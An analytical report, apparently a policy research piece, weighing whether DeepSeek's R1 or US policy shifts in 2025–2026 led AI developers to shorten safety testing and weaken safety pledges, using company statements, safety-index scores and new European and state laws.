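Altman's later concession that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models fits the company's conduct better, since OpenAI did release open weights, after he delayed them for more safety tests. His words and OpenAI's actions agree most closely here, and in this case a rival may have changed what the company released without making it hurry.

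By contrast, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called many of the claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated" in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what anyone following the industry should have expected. The essay was out by 29 January, when Willison (2025) linked to it.

He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek trained V3 most of a year after the American models it resembled, so a cost three or four times lower would have been normal. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models, by the equivalent of about a twofold difference in training cost. By this reasoning, V3 could have cost an eighth as much as its American counterparts and still been on trend. He thought the true gap was probably smaller than that.

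Amodei did think it was new that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that is closer to a rise in enmity, the dislike of losing to a particular rival, than to a fall in the leader's margin. He also wrote that V3 was the real innovation and should have made people take notice a month earlier, adding "we certainly did". Anthropic therefore seems to have first felt the competitive shock in December 2024, before R1 or either of Trump's orders.

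Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, which he had already argued for a few weeks earlier. He did not say that Anthropic would release models sooner or test them less. Like Altman, he had customers and investors to reassure, and could do so by playing down a rival. But both men faced the same news in the same week and only Altman promised to speed up, which is a reason to doubt that R1 put equal pressure on every American developer.

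### From months to days

The most serious testimony about safety effort appeared on 11 April in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Eight people told the newspaper that they had "just days" to evaluate new models, compared with several months previously. They were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025).

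City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023. One current tester said this was the time to be "more cautious, not less". Some researchers also said OpenAI was no longer testing rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. ChainCatcher's *British media* (2025) reports the complaint that too little time and too few resources went to finding and reducing risks.

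These witnesses knew at first hand how much time OpenAI spent on testing. Retellings of their accounts disagree about why OpenAI cut that time. City AM wrote that OpenAI was racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, all American companies. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) also attributed the cut to competition, but singled out open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek. The Financial Times named no rival in its headline or in the summary beneath it.

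The report offers some support for the idea that DeepSeek shortened OpenAI's tests if TechBriefly was right, but no particular support if City AM was right, because it would then describe a contest among American companies that was under way before R1. The retellings also leave unclear whether the eight people blamed competition themselves or the journalists supplied it as background. The report is therefore evidence for competition in general, and citing it as testimony about DeepSeek means relying on one version of a disputed detail.

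It is also unclear when testing time was cut. City AM compared testing in 2025 with the testing of GPT-4, and The Decoder, an AI news site, also said testing had become shorter since GPT-4's release. ChainCatcher instead placed the longer schedule only a few months before April 2025. A cut spread over two years would mostly predate R1 and the January orders, while a cut within a few months could be a response to either or both.

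In December 2024, OpenAI invited researchers to test o3-mini through an early-access programme that gave them about four weeks at most. If a tester had 26 weeks for GPT-4, four for o3-mini and one in April 2025, 22 of the 25 weeks lost would have gone before DeepSeek released R1. The comparison is rough, because o3-mini was a small model and OpenAI said the programme supplemented its formal testing. Still, it suggests that much of the change from months to days could have happened under Biden.

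### OpenAI's explanation

The newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times story, and a spokesperson referred it to the company's updated safety framework. OpenAI had published the update on 15 April, four days after the story. It gave four reasons for the revision in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025):

- Stronger models would soon need real safeguards, which take more planning than measuring what a model can do.
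- OpenAI could now improve and release models more often, because advances in reasoning brought new abilities without as much training.
- More companies were producing frontier models, so it mattered more that they shared safety work.
- OpenAI and others had learned from a year of using such frameworks.

Neither DeepSeek nor the government appears among these reasons. The growing number of competitors does, though OpenAI presents it as a reason to cooperate.

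The second reason is most relevant to the testers' complaint. OpenAI now runs automated tests on every model that its Preparedness Framework covers. It adds "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, when an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that its automated tests could keep up with a "faster cadence" and that deep dives would continue.

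A shorter schedule could thus mean that software now does in hours what used to take people weeks, or that OpenAI dropped the slower work. OpenAI says its automated tests measure proxies for danger, and its deep dives check that the proxies are right. People can't do much of that checking in a few days, so automation answers only part of the complaint.

The technical explanation still deserves weight, because Amodei had described the same change in January. He wrote that companies were still spending very little on the trial-and-reward stage of training, so raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought "huge gains". For a while, several companies could produce good reasoning models at the same time, and all were hurrying to scale up the method.

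If Amodei was right, the new training method is a confounder. It allowed DeepSeek to build R1 cheaply and American developers to improve their models more often, and both would have happened even if no American executive had worried about DeepSeek. More frequent releases would also have left less time to test each model, unless companies hired more testers. OpenAI had an interest in preferring this explanation to the charge of cutting corners, but Amodei was not defending any company's testing schedule when he gave it.

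Changes to OpenAI's list of risks are slight evidence that policy had an effect. Of the four dangers that Biden's order had asked about, OpenAI in April 2025 kept biological weapons and cyber-attacks among the risks it measures before each covered launch. It moved self-replication to a category for further research and removed persuasion, which includes influence operations, from its framework. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that testing for disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary.

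OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion is weak evidence for the policy explanation. That explanation predicts that developers would drop work officials no longer wanted, and Trump's administration was openly hostile to government work on misinformation. But OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks into the research category, although nothing in Trump's orders suggested less concern about nuclear weapons.

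### Promises that depend on rivals

Critics paid more attention to a clause about competitors. OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. The company must first rigorously confirm the rival's release. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

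R1 could not have triggered this clause, because it was roughly level with o1, and OpenAI held that even its own most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks without safeguards. The clause is about a future rival, which R1 had made easier to imagine. But OpenAI was also considering several other competitors, and it did not say which had prompted the change.

The seemingly strict conditions would be easier to meet if the rival's model were open-weight. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, so almost any protection on OpenAI's servers would count as stronger. OpenAI could also argue that its own model added little risk, because people could already download a model that posed the same danger. It would still have to announce the decision, and that condition might restrain it most.

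Google had moved in the same direction two months earlier. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote in the first version of its safety framework that if a model reached a warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests. Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), issued on 4 February, weakened this to a response plan that "may involve" a hold. Google added that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether" other organisations adopted similar ones.

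Google's stated reason was that some safeguards achieve little unless every company with equally capable models applies them. Security is the clearest example, because expensive protections at Google do very little for the public if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from a careless company. The problem is real, but it also gives Google a principled reason to spend less.

Google issued version 2.0 fifteen days after R1 and twelve days after Trump's replacement order, but the date is weak evidence that either prompted it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. That month, Google DeepMind said it aimed to put its framework into practice by early 2025. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reports that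 the company announced the new version ahead of the Paris summit. Google might have written the sentence about other organisations in the two weeks before the release, or months earlier.

In September 2025 Google dropped that sentence from the overview of version 3.0 but kept the idea in its criteria for accepting risk. Google reasoned that if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". One security standard it accepts is to match what other companies apply to similar models.

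Clauses like these let a company lower its safeguards in response to competition without breaking any promise. They also make later testimony harder to interpret, because a developer that relaxes its safeguards can cite its 2025 policy and name a rival as the reason, whether or not that was the real reason.

### Anthropic blames both

Anthropic came closest to naming the government as a cause. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It repeated this commitment in later versions up to May 2025, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes, but replaced it on 24 February 2026.

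Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the country had "an anti-regulatory political climate", and one company could hardly meet the requirements for the most capable models alone. For the third, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security against state-backed thieves was not currently possible and would probably need government help.

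The second reason concerns what developers had expected from government. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, it hoped that the dangers would be plain by the time the strictest requirements applied, and that governments would by then be helping to coordinate the industry's safeguards. Its promise relied partly on future regulation. Anthropic wrote that by 2026 policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and discussion of safety had gained little traction at the federal level. The text of Trump's orders does not show this loss of expected rules, but Anthropic gave it as a reason for its decision.

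Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives another explanation, a collective action problem in which each developer would be better off if all were careful but loses by being careful alone. If one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. In comments to Business Insider, the company cited both "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

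None of these accounts singles out DeepSeek, and the timing doesn't fit a response to R1 well. Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause when it revised its policy in March and May 2025, within four months of R1's release, but it kept the promise both times. In May it also turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse.

Anthropic's own models may explain the timing better. The company wrote that it was changing the policy "*before* we reach these higher levels". It weakened its own promise to pause shortly before that promise might have begun to constrain it.

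Anthropic's decision to drop a promise about what it would do later is not yet a measured fall in safety effort. The company took on new duties at the same time, including a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. The new policy also commits it to do more if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, so better behaviour by rivals could lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

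The reason about ambiguous thresholds doesn't obviously involve rivals or regulators. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the result was still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Fast releases can thus weaken the evidence about safety even when nobody shortens a test.

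### Who had a reason to shade the story

| Who spoke | When | Change described | Cause named | Reason to shade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | January 2025 | Earlier releases | Competition | Reassuring customers and investors |
| Amodei | January 2025 | None at Anthropic | Competition, which he played down | The same, and his case for export controls |
| Google, in its framework | February 2025 | Safeguards that may depend on others | Competitors' conduct | Keeping its freedom to act |
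| Eight staff and testers | April 2025 | Days of testing instead of months | Competition, in the retellings | Wanting more time for their own work |
| OpenAI, in its framework | April 2025 | More frequent releases, automated tests | Better training methods, and possible future rivals | Answering the charge of rushed tests |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | End of the promise to pause | Competition, government and unclear thresholds | Its support for regulation |

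Competition appears in nearly every row and government in one, but this count is biased towards competition. Blaming a rival makes a company's own choice look forced and strengthens the case for lighter rules, as OpenAI did in March 2025 when it told the White House that R1 showed America's lead was narrowing. Admitting to less testing because regulators had left would give them a reason to return, so one would expect companies to avoid mentioning policy whether or not it mattered.

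Honest witnesses would also tend to credit competition over policy. A tester sees a deadline move and hears which launch it is for, but most employees notice nothing when the Commerce Department stops asking for reports.

Anthropic's statement is less of an exception than it seems. None of the speakers in the table said that their company does less because no official checks its work. Anthropic blamed weak regulation for a different reason, which is that no rule binds its rivals. Since it supports regulation, this was easy for it to say. In its account, competition causes the harm and regulation would have limited it, which is the interaction in the worked example. Either a law that bound every developer or the disappearance of its rivals would remove much of the reason for dropping the promise, so its testimony cannot be used to divide the blame between competition and weak regulation.

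The eight people who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times are harder to dismiss. They were criticising a company that employed them or gave them access, and they gained nothing by making its choice look unavoidable. If they did blame competition, it was not to excuse OpenAI. Their account is therefore the best evidence that the company cut its testing time, and OpenAI's reply did not dispute that the time had become shorter.

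They were less likely to know why the tests lasted as long as they did. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed", so the employee could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it. Someone in that position knows how many days the tests lasted but may have only heard the reason from a colleague.

Having several witnesses is therefore stronger evidence of how long the tests were than of why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester is three times as likely to blame competition if it was the cause as if it was not. Accounts from eight testers would multiply the odds that competition was the cause by 3⁸, or 6,561, if each had reached that conclusion independently, but only by three if they were all repeating what one manager had told them.

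By Collier's tests, Altman's post comes closest to a smoking gun for competition, since he would have been unlikely to promise earlier launches in a post about R1 if R1 had not affected him. But it states only an intention, and only about release pace. The Financial Times report passes the hoop test for both explanations, and it would support competition more strongly if the original article quotes a tester on the cause. Anthropic's mention of the political climate would be a smoking gun for policy if a company opposed to regulation had written it.

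The most useful witnesses would be the employees who prepared their companies' answers to the Commerce Department's 2024 survey. They could say whether anyone ran a test because the government would ask about it, and whether the company kept running that test after January 2025.

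## Comparisons: developers and countries with different exposure

Staff and testers could describe how safety work changed but were less likely to know why, and companies had reasons to blame their rivals. Comparing developers does not depend on anyone's account of motives. Trump's orders applied to every American developer, so if one developer's safety effort fell much further than another's, the orders alone would be a poor explanation. R1 would be a better one because it did not threaten every company equally.

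R1 competed most directly with OpenAI and Meta. DeepSeek's free app offered the kind of reasoning model that OpenAI was then reserving for paying customers. Meta, like DeepSeek, gave away the weights of its models, and R1 gave Meta's users a stronger free alternative. Anthropic sold mostly to businesses, and Google could pay for its AI work with advertising revenue. If R1 reduced safety effort, that effort should have fallen at OpenAI and Meta relative to Anthropic and Google.

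I leave xAI out of this first comparison because its owner, Elon Musk, worked in Trump's administration in early 2025, and that could explain xAI's record as easily as R1 could.

### OpenAI's safety grades went up

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has asked panels of experts to grade AI companies four times. Reviewers receive a file of evidence on each company and give it letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute averages the grades into a score on the American college scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The first edition, the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), came out on 11 December 2024, less than six weeks before R1. For the second, the *AI Safety Index* (2025) of July, the institute gathered evidence between 24 March and 24 June 2025, so it is the first to cover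 the months after R1 and Trump's orders. The table adds the scores from December 2025 and from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of July 2026:

| Company | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
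| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| *Number of indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

Between December 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI's score rose by 0.78, more than any other company's. OpenAI and Meta gained about 0.60 on average, compared with 0.36 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Taken at face value, this difference-in-differences comparison would suggest that direct competition from R1 improved a company's safety practices by about a quarter of a grade.

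OpenAI's gain seems to reflect greater disclosure. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with being the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy, which it did after journalists revealed that the policy was highly restrictive. The institute also praised OpenAI's thorough answers to its questionnaire. OpenAI's grade for sharing information rose from D- to B. These are real improvements, but a company can make them while cutting its testing time.

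The risk assessment grade is the one most directly related to testing. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers before release. These grades barely changed between editions. OpenAI stayed at C and Anthropic at C+, while Google DeepMind fell from C to C- and Meta from D+ to D. But in April 2025, while the Future of Life Institute was collecting its evidence, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers had days to test models, down from months. If that report was right, the grades, which are based mainly on published documents, did not reflect the year's largest alleged change in testing. The institute warns that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

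The scoring also changed between editions. The institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 after the first edition and has added a few each time since. Only four reviewers sat on all four panels. Not every reviewer grades every area, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The score of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, halved in seven months, then returned to its starting level five months later. Much of that swing probably came from the scoring, since the company is unlikely to have abandoned half of its safety practices and restored them within a year. OpenAI's gain of 0.78 is not much larger than Z.ai's swings of about 0.5.

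The first edition is still useful as a record of opinion before R1. Its reviewers repeatedly pointed out that, without independent oversight, companies could not resist profit-driven incentives to cut corners, so concern about commercial pressure predates R1.

### Transparency fell most where R1 competed

Scores fell on the other repeated scorecard, as the competition explanation predicts. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their policy on whistleblowers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in May 2024 to about 41 in December 2025, close to the 37 recorded in the first edition in 2023.

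| Company | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Overlap with R1 | Who compiled its 2025 disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −37 | Open-weight models | The researchers |
| Meta | −29 | Open-weight models | Meta |
| OpenAI | −14 | Chatbot and reasoning models | OpenAI |
| Google | −6 | Some, in chatbots | Google |
| Anthropic | −5 | Some, in chatbots | The researchers |
| Amazon | −2 | Little | Amazon |

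Among the four companies in the main comparison, OpenAI and Meta fell by an average of 21.5 points, and Google and Anthropic by an average of 5.5. The 16-point gap is large and in the expected direction.

With only four companies, though, the pattern proves little. If R1 had no effect, the two exposed companies would still be the two biggest fallers one time in six. Sorting companies by exposure is also partly a matter of judgement, and knowing the results can bias it. IBM, for example, also publishes open-weight models and should have felt some pressure from R1, yet its score rose to 95, the highest in the index's history. IBM may never have been competing with DeepSeek for the same customers, because it sells to other businesses, whose lawyers and auditors ask for this sort of documentation.

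The 19 months between the two scores are also a problem. The 2024 edition came out in May of that year, eight months before R1 and Trump's orders, so a company that stopped disclosing information in autumn 2024 would look the same as one that stopped in February 2025.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the 2025 edition was the first to change the questions, and the researchers deliberately made several harder to satisfy. The changes probably distort the comparison between companies, since a company that had earned its 2024 points on questions the researchers then dropped had further to fall. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Of the companies scored in both years, only Mistral and Anthropic stopped submitting one, so the researchers compiled their disclosures from public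 sources. Anthropic lost only 5 points in these circumstances, so the missing report alone may not explain Mistral's sharp drop.

Most of the index's questions are not about safety. Five concern a model's risks, another five concern the measures taken against them, and others cover monitoring after release. A third of the index deals with training data, computing power, energy use and other inputs. A company that stops publishing its water consumption therefore loses a point without making anybody less safe. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

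I think the index shows Meta and OpenAI becoming more secretive than Anthropic and Google over this period. Competition could explain this, since a company with a close rival has more to lose by explaining its methods. Greater secrecy doesn't establish that they also tested less. Wan and colleagues instead argue that the scores differ so much between companies that they mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, not industry-wide pressures.

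### New rules in Europe, California and New York

Other governments were adding requirements while Washington was removing them, which gives a second kind of variation. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Any developer that sells such a model in the EU must document it and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, and the duties go further because the order did not require developers to run tests. Under the Act as adopted, however, the European Commission could not fine a model developer until August 2026.

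A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute was still urging DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Meta to sign.

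If the Code improved safety documents, the grades for safety frameworks should have risen more among its signatories:

| Company | Code of Practice | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Signed | D- | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | D- | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | Refused | F | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | F | D+ | D+ | D |

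From July 2025 to July 2026, the three full signatories each improved by one to two steps and Meta improved by one. Meta's overall score rose by 0.26, slightly more than any signatory's. Although Meta refused the Code, it still had to comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. The comparison is therefore between two routes to the same legal duty, and it provides little evidence about the effect of the duty itself.

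On average, the five companies' grades for their safety frameworks rose by a full letter between December 2024 and July 2025, but by only about a third of a letter in the following twelve months. The larger gain came in the period that included R1's release and the January orders, before the European duties began. The most likely reason is that developers had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. Meta and xAI were among those that had not yet done so in December 2024, when both got an F. Companies also knew the European duties were coming, because the Act was already law. They published their frameworks despite a hostile White House and competition from a cheap Chinese model.

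Risk assessment grades rose and then fell. Between July and December 2025, as the European duties took effect, Anthropic went from C+ to B, OpenAI from C to B, Google DeepMind from C- to C+ and xAI from F to D, while Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, stayed at D. DeepSeek and Z.ai had not signed either, but their grades also rose, which weakens the case that the Code caused the gains. By July 2026, many of the gains had gone. Anthropic and OpenAI had slipped from B to C+, xAI from D to D-, and DeepSeek and Z.ai back to F. Google DeepMind kept its C+, and Meta rose from D to D+.

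California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers large developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. They must publish a safety framework, and they must publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they launch a new frontier model. When OpenAI released the Deep Research card 23 days late in 2025, it broke a promise but not a law. A similar delay for a new frontier model would now be illegal. Counting late cards before and after January 2026 would be a good test of whether developers comply with a rule while competition stays high, though neither index tracks lateness from one release to the next.

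California's law set a low minimum standard for the largest companies. Its findings, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, state that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry practice. Legislators wanted to make reporting consistent and bring in developers that lagged behind. The minimum would affect the largest companies only if competition pushed them down to it.

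New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It also requires large developers to publish safety plans and gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. The legal news site Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the act would take effect on 1 January 2027. Until then, it could influence companies only through their expectations, and Trump's order against state AI laws, also issued in December 2025, gave them a reason to expect less from it.

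Companies responded to these laws mostly by changing their written policies. As the American and European deadlines approached, five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 findings. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

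If both forces were at work, one might expect longer documents with weaker promises, because the laws required documents and competition discouraged promises of restraint. SB 53 may also have contributed to the weaker promises. Under that law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a firm promise to pause creates a legal risk that saying the company "may consider" a pause does not. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use this kind of language for important decisions, and that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. But it did not list the law among its reasons, and a $1 million fine is trivial for a company of its size, so I would not put much weight on this possibility.

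Stelling and colleagues also scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they did.

### Developers outside American policy

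The worked example used a European developer that faced R1 without the change in American policy. The closest real equivalent is Mistral, a French company that competes with the same rivals, answers to the EU and signed the Code. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies, with a score of 0.33, and urged it to publish a safety framework. This seems to count against the idea that strict government makes companies careful. But the institute had never graded Mistral before, so the score doesn't show whether its record was improving or worsening. The Code also requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office, where a panel working from public documents would not find them.

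The transparency index does have both before and after scores for Mistral. Mistral lost 37 points, while the five American companies in the table lost 11 on average. Oddly, the difference suggests that American policy made developers 26 points *more* transparent than they would have been. The safety index gives a similar result for Z.ai, the only Chinese company with a grade from before R1. Its score fell by 0.49 by July 2025, while the five American companies gained an average of 0.48, which implies that the policy turn improved grades by nearly a full letter.

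I don't believe either number. Each depends on a single company whose score fluctuated, probably for reasons related to the scoring. But the two results do show that American developers' published records did not deteriorate relative to those of developers elsewhere. If the policy turn had caused a large and visible retreat, I would expect at least one of these comparisons to show it.

Chinese companies are also an imperfect comparison group. They faced the competitive shock too, since Alibaba and Z.ai compete with DeepSeek at home. They are subject to Chinese AI regulations, which changed on their own schedule. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute conceded that it was grading them on practices such as self-governance and publishing policies, which matter less in Chinese corporate culture because the state already regulates. The institute later gave reviewers a briefing on Chinese rules,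 and by 2026 it was also showing them the relevant provisions of the EU Code and the American state laws. These additions probably make the grading fairer, but they also mean that policy may have changed the reviewers' expectations as well as the companies' behaviour.

A deeper problem with these comparisons is that no frontier developer is really outside any government's policy, because a company usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. If the EU requires a test, OpenAI runs it once and American users benefit too, so comparing the European and American versions of the product would show no effect even if the law had worked perfectly. Comparing companies by headquarters also fails, because the EU's duties apply to any company that sells there. European rules may have sustained American developers' safety work in the second half of 2025, after the US government had stopped asking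 for it, which would make the effect of the policy turn look smaller than it was.

DeepSeek faced no American requirement to publish safety tests, and it published no detailed safety results when it released R1 in January 2025. The revised R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, did report safety tests. In it, Guo and colleagues judged the model's own safety to be moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and better when combined with the filter on DeepSeek's service. *Nature* reported that the team added detail on safety in response to peer reviewers. So DeepSeek had a reason to disclose its tests that did not come from a rival or a regulator, but the results appeared eight months after anyone could download the model.

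## Kimi K3 in July 2026: a second Chinese release under a different US policy

Every American developer faced both R1 and Trump's January 2025 orders, so comparing developers could not separate the effects of the two. A later Chinese release might help separate them if it arrived while US policy was moving in the opposite direction. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which alarmed some commentators as much as R1 had. Six weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release.

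In the worked example, R1 fits the cell where a competitive shock coincides with the policy turn and testing falls to 5 weeks. K3 is closer to the cell with the shock but without the policy turn, where testing falls only to 8 weeks. If the two releases had been equally strong shocks and nothing else had changed, the difference between developers' responses would show how government pressure affects a developer with a close rival. Neither condition held, but the K3 episode can still be used to test some of the explanations for 2025.

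### A voluntary review, cut from 90 days to 30

The order was a response to an American model, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic restricted access to it. According to Fortune (2026), the White House was considering an order after the announcement.

Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May, with technology chief executives around him, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser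 in March, all spoke to him in the last day before the planned signing.

The developers were divided over the review. Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured it, and a source told Semafor the same about OpenAI. Both companies had already limited their strongest cyber models to vetted partners, so early government access would have changed their plans less than Meta's or xAI's.

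Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June, with the 90 days cut to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Its managing director thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considered the cut to 30 days the only substantive change. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, also found the signed text nearly identical to a leaked draft.

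The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the review:

- Officials would design a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would select together.

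Trump also ruled out using the order to create a compulsory licence. His administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley wanted Congress to revive the idea.

Biden's order required companies to send reports but did not restrict when they could release models. Trump's review was optional, but a company that took part might have to wait up to a month before release. The review covered a narrower set of dangers, leaving out biological weapons and loss of control. It is also harder to study because its threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covered.

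In late June the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others already did, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Two weeks after K3's release, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether participation was really voluntary as open questions. Officials settled the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

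Government pressure was therefore rising in July 2026 mainly because developers knew that a review was coming and that officials wanted them to take part. They did not know exactly what the review would involve.

### How close Kimi K3 came to the frontier

K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a score that combines many tests, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* based its claim partly on K3 beating both models in a ranking of front-end coding. As recently as April, US government testers had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading US models.

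Most specialists thought K3 still trailed the best closed models. Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind, and probably six, and suspected that its benchmark results overstated its ability. A preliminary score on Epoch AI's index put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

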